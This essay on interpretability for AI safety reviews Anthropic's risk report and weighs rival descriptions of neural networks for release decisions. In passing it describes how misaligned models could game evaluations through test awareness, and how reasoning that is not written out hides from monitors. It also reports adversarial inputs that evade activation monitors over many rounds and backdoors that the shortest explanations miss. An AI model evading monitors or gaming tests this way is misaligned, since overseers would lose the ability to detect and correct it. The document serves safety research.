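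If three independent pieces of evidence each reduce the odds of misalignment by a factor of four, together they reduce them by a factor of 64, but if all three would fail for the same reason, the combined reduction may be little more than a factor of four. Test awareness is one such reason, because a misaligned model that recognised tests could do well in every behavioural evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that test awareness may be more common than it believes. Evidence from a model's internals could be especially valuable because it won't necessarily fail when the behavioural tests do.

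In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic's assessment was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

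Interpretability therefore contributed little to METR's conclusion that the risk was low. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, an evaluator doesn't need to know whether it represents deception as one direction or fifty features. That question becomes important once evaluators can no longer rule out that ability, and the reviewers did not think the available evidence could then show that the risk was low.

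Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models or repeat any of the interpretability work, so the review does not test whether the methods are reliable. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

METR had much more access for a separate November review of the risks of AI automating AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

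An argument from limited capabilities is harder to make for later models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor of written reasoning has less to read. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

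## Choosing between descriptions when safety depends on it

METR's reviewers judged that the limited capabilities of Anthropic's models kept the risk low, so they did not have to choose between rival descriptions of those models. Developers of more capable models will need a rule for choosing. Philosophers of science have proposed several, but these rules can favour different descriptions of the same network. Nobody would need a rule if features and curves simply described a network at different levels, as anatomy and chemistry both describe a body.

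### Whether features and curves differ in level

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels of explanation for systems that process information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these levels with a cash register.

- The computational level concerns what the system does and why. The register adds up prices.
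- The representational or algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its information and what steps it follows. The register could use decimal, binary or Roman numerals. With decimal numerals, it adds the last digits first and carries if necessary.
- The implementation level concerns the parts that carry out the steps, such as gears or a silicon chip.

For a model that wraps text, the computational level is the task of ending a line when the next word won't fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place matrix multiplication at the implementation level and point out that researchers already know essentially everything about it. Researchers lack an account of the algorithmic level, which lies between these two.

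Features and curves are both at that middle level because they describe how the model represents a quantity such as the character count, much as decimal and binary are two ways to write a number. The two explanations of month arithmetic are also at this level, since moving around a circle and adding in base 10 are different algorithms for the same task. Two accounts at the same level must either translate into each other or conflict, so separating levels doesn't remove the need to choose between them.

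Descriptions of neurons are harder to assign to a single level. A statement about which numbers a neuron multiplies belongs to the implementation level, but "this neuron detects Texas" is also a claim about what the neuron represents, so it connects two levels.

Marr's scheme can still rule out some accounts. As He and colleagues explain, an algorithm has to perform the task and be one that the parts can carry out. The list of ten features and the curve both pass, but a straight-line representation of the character count fails the second requirement because an attention head could not use it to compare the count with the line width.

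The scheme can also show that two teams are answering different questions. He et al. apply it to deception, where the computational level concerns what would count as lying for an AI system. They consider this level underexplored, since most research has looked for the parts of the model responsible for deception. Two teams that find different "deception features" may disagree about the model, or they may just mean different things by deception.

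For the middle level, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a standard they call explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations. This is stricter than matching the output, but we can't use it to choose between the ten features and the curve, because they rebuild nearly the same activations.

### Simplicity and other virtues

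If two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the one with more explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect about a dozen from the philosophy of science and apply them to interpretability. They consider three the most important for choosing between explanations. Fruitfulness is success in predicting data that nobody had when they devised the explanation. Simplicity has several meanings. The third virtue is being hard to vary, for which they give each explanation *E* of the data *x* a score:

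$$hv(E) = \log P(x \mid E) - k(E).$$

The first term increases with fit, and *k* measures complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers the score. Suppose a steering experiment fails on questions about Tuesdays, and the researcher adds "except on Tuesdays" to the explanation. This improves the fit but also increases the complexity penalty, so the exception is justified only if the gain in fit is larger than the added penalty.

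Simplicity can mean few entities, a short description in bits, or a short computer program that generates the explanation. Ordinary SAE training rewards having few active features. Ayonrinde and others earlier judged SAEs by description length instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this avoided unwanted feature splitting and gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

Description length also makes the choice depend on measurements. Suppose we record positions on the weekday circle to the nearest degree. If every angle is equally common, each position takes log<sub>2</sub> 360, or about 8.5 bits. If activations always lie within six degrees of one of seven days, there are only 7 × 13 = 91 possible positions, and each takes about 6.5 bits. The seven-state description has to list the seven days first, but it then saves about two bits per activation. If activations were spread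 around the whole circle, the seven-state description would have no code for most of them. The small shifts that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that seven states would give the shorter description there.

The best argument for preferring simple explanations is that a complicated one can more easily fit accidents in the data, so its success is weaker evidence that it will hold in new cases. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability has no agreed measure of simplicity. They favour the proof-based comparison that Jaburi helped develop for permutation networks, because it rewards both fit and simplicity, though it doesn't yet work for large models.

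Choosing the shortest description is also a problem for safety because it gives little weight to rare events, however harmful they are. A backdoor might respond to only one input in a million. An explanation that omits it might need 20 extra bits each time the backdoor is triggered, while describing the backdoor might take 1,000 bits. The explanation that omits it is then shorter overall until the data include 50 such inputs, which takes about 50 million inputs in total. The shortest explanation of a smaller sample would therefore leave out the backdoor, which is what an auditor wants to find.

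### Interventions, proportionality and stability

Developers want to know what will happen if they change a model, which suggests choosing the description that best predicts this. Similarly, James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation holds that *X* causes *Y* if, in some circumstances, an intervention on *X* would change *Y*. Many descriptions pass this test, so Woodward adds further standards for choosing between them.

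One criterion is proportionality, an idea from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Suppose a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. "Its being scarlet caused her to peck" is too specific, because any other red would have worked. "Its being coloured caused her to peck" is too broad, because she ignores blue. "Its being red caused her to peck" is about right. In *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward separates the two faults. The broad claim is false about what would happen under some interventions, while the narrow one leaves out the fact that other reds would also work. He treats proportionality as a matter of degree, so a claim can omit something without being false.

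Claude's line-breaking mechanism is an example of how the standard works. If a line holds 50 characters and the next word needs nine, the model should start a new line whenever the current one already has 42 or more.

- "The count was 42" is like "scarlet", because it omits that 43 would have had the same effect.
- "The feature for about 35 to 55 characters was active" is like "coloured", because a count of 36 would leave enough room for the word.
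- "The count was at least 42" is like "red".

That last claim holds only for lines of 50 characters and words that need nine characters. "Fewer characters remain than the next word needs" holds for any line length and any word. Woodward calls this property stability: a causal relation is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. By both standards, then, a developer should monitor the characters remaining and the length of the next word. Neither standard settles whether to treat those quantities as features or as positions on a curve, but knowing what to monitor may matter more.

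The main objection is that interventionism places almost no limits on what can count as a variable. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the exact definition of proportionality can't be used to choose between levels of description, while a stricter version favors explanations so general that they are nearly empty. For example, a variable defined to equal 1 in whatever states make the model end a line would be perfectly proportional but explain nothing. A probe trained only on labels is close to such a variable. It may detect harmful requests very well, but a developer still wouldn't know what it responds to or when it will stop working.

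Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, responds to such criticisms by reformulating proportionality and adding conditional irrelevance. Fine detail is conditionally irrelevant if it makes no further difference to the outcome once the broader variable is fixed. Researchers can test this in a network. For example, eight characters remain on a 50-character line after 42 characters, and on a 100-character line after 92. If the model treats the two cases alike, a monitor can ignore count and width and record only their difference. The test doesn't fully answer Franklin-Hall, because somebody still has to propose the broader variable, but it shows whether a proposed variable leaves out anything that matters.

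### The network's own parts

Mechanism realists recommend describing a system in terms of the parts that produce its behavior. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that safety requires knowledge of these parts. Nobody can test every input, so developers need to understand how a system's parts work together to anticipate what it will do in new situations.

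Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. A tool that highlights the most influential part of an image would have shown that the error came from the label, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook ask what a similar weakness would mean in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

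Realism is also useful for the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, since a developer who traces them can see that removing calendar arithmetic would damage ordinary addition. A network's parts also operate on every input, including inputs that push activations off-manifold, where a curve fitted to natural activations may not apply.

But it is not obvious which things count as the network's own parts. Kästner and Crook include circuits and subspaces as well as neurons. Carl Craver, whose work on mechanisms in neuroscience has shaped this debate, holds that mechanisms span several levels of organisation. Williams and colleagues, who cite Craver, give the example of a brain cell. The opening and closing of ion channels explains its firing, which can in turn be one step in a larger mechanism. Realism of this kind requires only that a proposed part plays a causal role in the network, so it doesn't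 favour neurons over curves. A curve that attention heads read and rotate may meet that requirement.

A second objection comes from multiple realizability, the fact that different arrangements of parts can perform the same function, as gears and silicon can both add. If a network can produce a harmful behaviour in several ways, evidence about one mechanism doesn't settle whether the network is safe. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with brains in this respect. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. Similarly, when researchers remove some attention heads from a language model, later components partly make up for the loss.

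Monitors have the same problem. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model answer harmful requests while its activations looked harmless. These inputs evaded every type of monitor they tested, including SAEs and probes, and the jailbreaks still worked more than 90 percent of the time. When they retrained a monitor on each successful attack and attacked it again, the attacks kept succeeding for more than 70 rounds. The repeated attacks relied on adjusting the numbers that represent the input text inside the model, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do, so the result is most worrying for models with published weights.

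Multiple realizability limits what mechanism-level evidence can prove, but doesn't make that evidence irrelevant. According to *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024), a network would be a "mere" implementation of a function only if someone had specified the function completely. Psychologists rarely do so, which means a working implementation can change their theory of the function. The same is likely true of deception, because seeing how a model deceives people may change what evaluators look for.

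Researchers can also test for alternative mechanisms directly. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain region that mice use to plan movements, which is present in both hemispheres. When scientists briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it didn't recover in time for the movement. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. An auditor who suspects that a model has two mechanisms for a behaviour can similarly disable them one at a time and then together.

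### Several real patterns

Pluralists deny that there must be one best description, and choose between descriptions according to their purpose. They can still reject some descriptions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tests whether a pattern is really present in some data by asking whether it allows a shorter description than listing every item. An image of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few errors, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the errors takes far fewer bits.

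Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both can get rich betting on their predictions, because Jones can place more bets with less work. Dennett thinks the choice between such patterns may depend on several practical matters, including "how dangerous errors are". Mazviita Chirimuuta has similarly argued that models in neuroscience simplify the brain for particular purposes.

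The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this view well. A developer can use the map of pleasantness and intensity for summaries and the named emotions for predicting blackmail, without deciding which description is true.

Pluralism has more trouble when the two descriptions disagree about something important. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which can't conflict. Dennett thinks this comparison is misleading. He imagines two interpretations of a woman named Ella that are about equally reliable in the long run. One predicts that she will kill herself, and the other that she won't. The supporter of whichever interpretation turns out wrong can call the failure noise, as the other side did with earlier failures.

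Safety teams should take this example seriously, because they can't use a good average record to decide which description to trust in the one case that matters. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about "pragmatic" interpretability, which judges methods by measurable success on a task. They argue that researchers also need to explain when that success will carry over to new conditions.

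Dennett thinks no deeper fact settles which interpretation states Ella's real beliefs, but he accepts that a sufficiently detailed physical examination might have predicted what she would do. Researchers can't examine a person that closely, but they can run a network on the input in dispute. The result may show that one description made a false prediction about that input, though both descriptions can still be real patterns. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which applies Dennett's idea to language in neural networks, is hopeful about interpretability but doubts that it will show cleanly which algorithms are real. A developer who shares that doubt has less reason to wait to learn which description is true, and more reason to test the predictions on which a decision depends.

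### How much evidence is enough

The rules so far concern which description is better supported or more useful, but a developer also has to decide when the support is strong enough to act on. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. No evidence proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough. We should demand more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

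Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* also argues against keeping values out of scientific reasoning. One of its examples is testing whether dioxin causes cancer in animals. A strict statistical threshold produces fewer false alarms, which spares industry unnecessary regulation, but it misses more real dangers to the public. Researchers who can't reduce both kinds of error have to weigh one against the other.

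Critics reply that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Rudner anticipated this and answered that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that science has adequate standards of its own for judging evidence and that evidence can't resolve some disagreements about social values, so bringing values in would make scientific conclusions less justified. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

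Much of this dispute doesn't affect a decision to release a model, because the company has to act, and how it should act clearly depends on how much harm an error would do. But there is a practical reason to judge how probable an account is separately from deciding how to act on it. If an interpretability team exaggerates the probability of a worrying account because the harm would be serious, and managers then multiply that probability by the size of the harm, the company counts the harm twice.

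Suppose that two accounts of a model fit the evidence equally well. One implies a 1 percent chance of harm and the other 20 percent. The harm would cost 50, in whatever units the developer uses, and further testing would prevent it at a cost of 1. If *q* is the probability that the second account is true, the expected cost of releasing the model without testing is

$$50\,\big[(1-q)\times 0.01 + q\times 0.20\big] = 0.5 + 9.5q.$$

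Testing is worthwhile if this exceeds 1, which requires *q* to be greater than 0.5/9.5, or about 5 percent. The developer should therefore run the test even if they think the reassuring account is almost certainly correct. If testing prevented only half of the expected harm, the threshold would rise to about 16 percent.

The threshold also depends on how large the harm is compared with the cost of testing.

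| Cost of the harm (testing costs 1) | Test if the probability of the second account exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | Never worthwhile |
| 10 | 47% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | 5% |
| More than 100 | Always worthwhile |

The choice of description doesn't affect the decision to test at either end of the table. If the harm exceeds 100, even the reassuring description justifies the test, so a developer facing a possible catastrophe can test without first settling which description is right.

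Two accounts can fit the data equally well and still differ in probability. If the data are equally probable under both accounts, they don't change the accounts' relative odds. Someone who initially gave the second account a 10 percent chance should still give it 10 percent after any amount of such evidence, and so should still run the test.

Anyone who wants to delay a release can abuse this kind of caution by inventing more pessimistic accounts. Suppose the developer gives the second account only a 1 percent chance, so the test isn't worthwhile. A critic then proposes ten more accounts, each also implying a 20 percent chance of harm. If the developer gives each a 0.5 percent chance, the combined probability of the pessimistic accounts rises to 6 percent and the test becomes worthwhile, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

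One remedy is to set aside a fixed probability in advance, say 2 percent, for accounts that nobody has worked out or tested. New accounts share this reserve until evidence supports them. In the example, the total would stay at 3 percent, and the developer wouldn't pay for the test. The reserve shouldn't be zero, since scientists have often overlooked a theory that later proved correct. A critic should also have to say what the new account predicts that the existing ones don't, which makes it harder to invent accounts at will.

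A company in a hurry could commit the opposite abuse by setting the reserve very low or inventing reassuring accounts of its own. It would be better for someone with no stake in the release to set the reserve before the results are known.

### A procedure for separating accounts

The rules conflict less in practice than in theory, because most of them recommend looking for a test before choosing a description. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the unit of explanation, whether a neuron, a feature or a curve, as a hypothesis to test. Their advice and the rules above suggest a five-step procedure.

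1. **State the question.** Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know and the interventions they will consider. For example, changing a layer can show that this alters refusals on the prompts tested, but not that the layer contains the only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks.
2. **Translate each account into the other.** The developer works out what the planned intervention or monitor would do under both. If the results are the same in every relevant case, either account will do.
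3. **Find inputs or interventions on which the accounts disagree.** Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look the same and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, nobody can separate a model's representation of sentiment from its representation of topic using texts in which the two always change together.
4. **Test there.** The test should measure the steps between cause and effect as well as the final answer, because different accounts can predict the same answer. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking how much a result depends on the method of measurement. The outcome may favour a different unit altogether, as when individual SAE features change with the random seed but the subspace they occupy does not.
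5. **If no test separates the accounts, prefer an action that is safe under both.**

The invented weekday network illustrates the last step. An alarm threshold of 0.9 on the Monday feature works if the network has seven separate states, but misses part of the dangerous range if the states form a continuous circle. A threshold of 0.77 covers that range. It also works for separate states, because Tuesday is 51 degrees from Monday and wouldn't set off the alarm even if its activations strayed by six degrees. A developer can therefore choose 0.77 without knowing which account is true.

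An action that is safe under both accounts will often cost more than this one. A company might have to run two monitors, keep a person in charge of important decisions, or limit which tools a model can use. It can compare those costs with the expected harm, as it did with the cost of testing. If it finds no acceptable action that is safe under both accounts, it can postpone the release until someone devises a test that distinguishes the two accounts.
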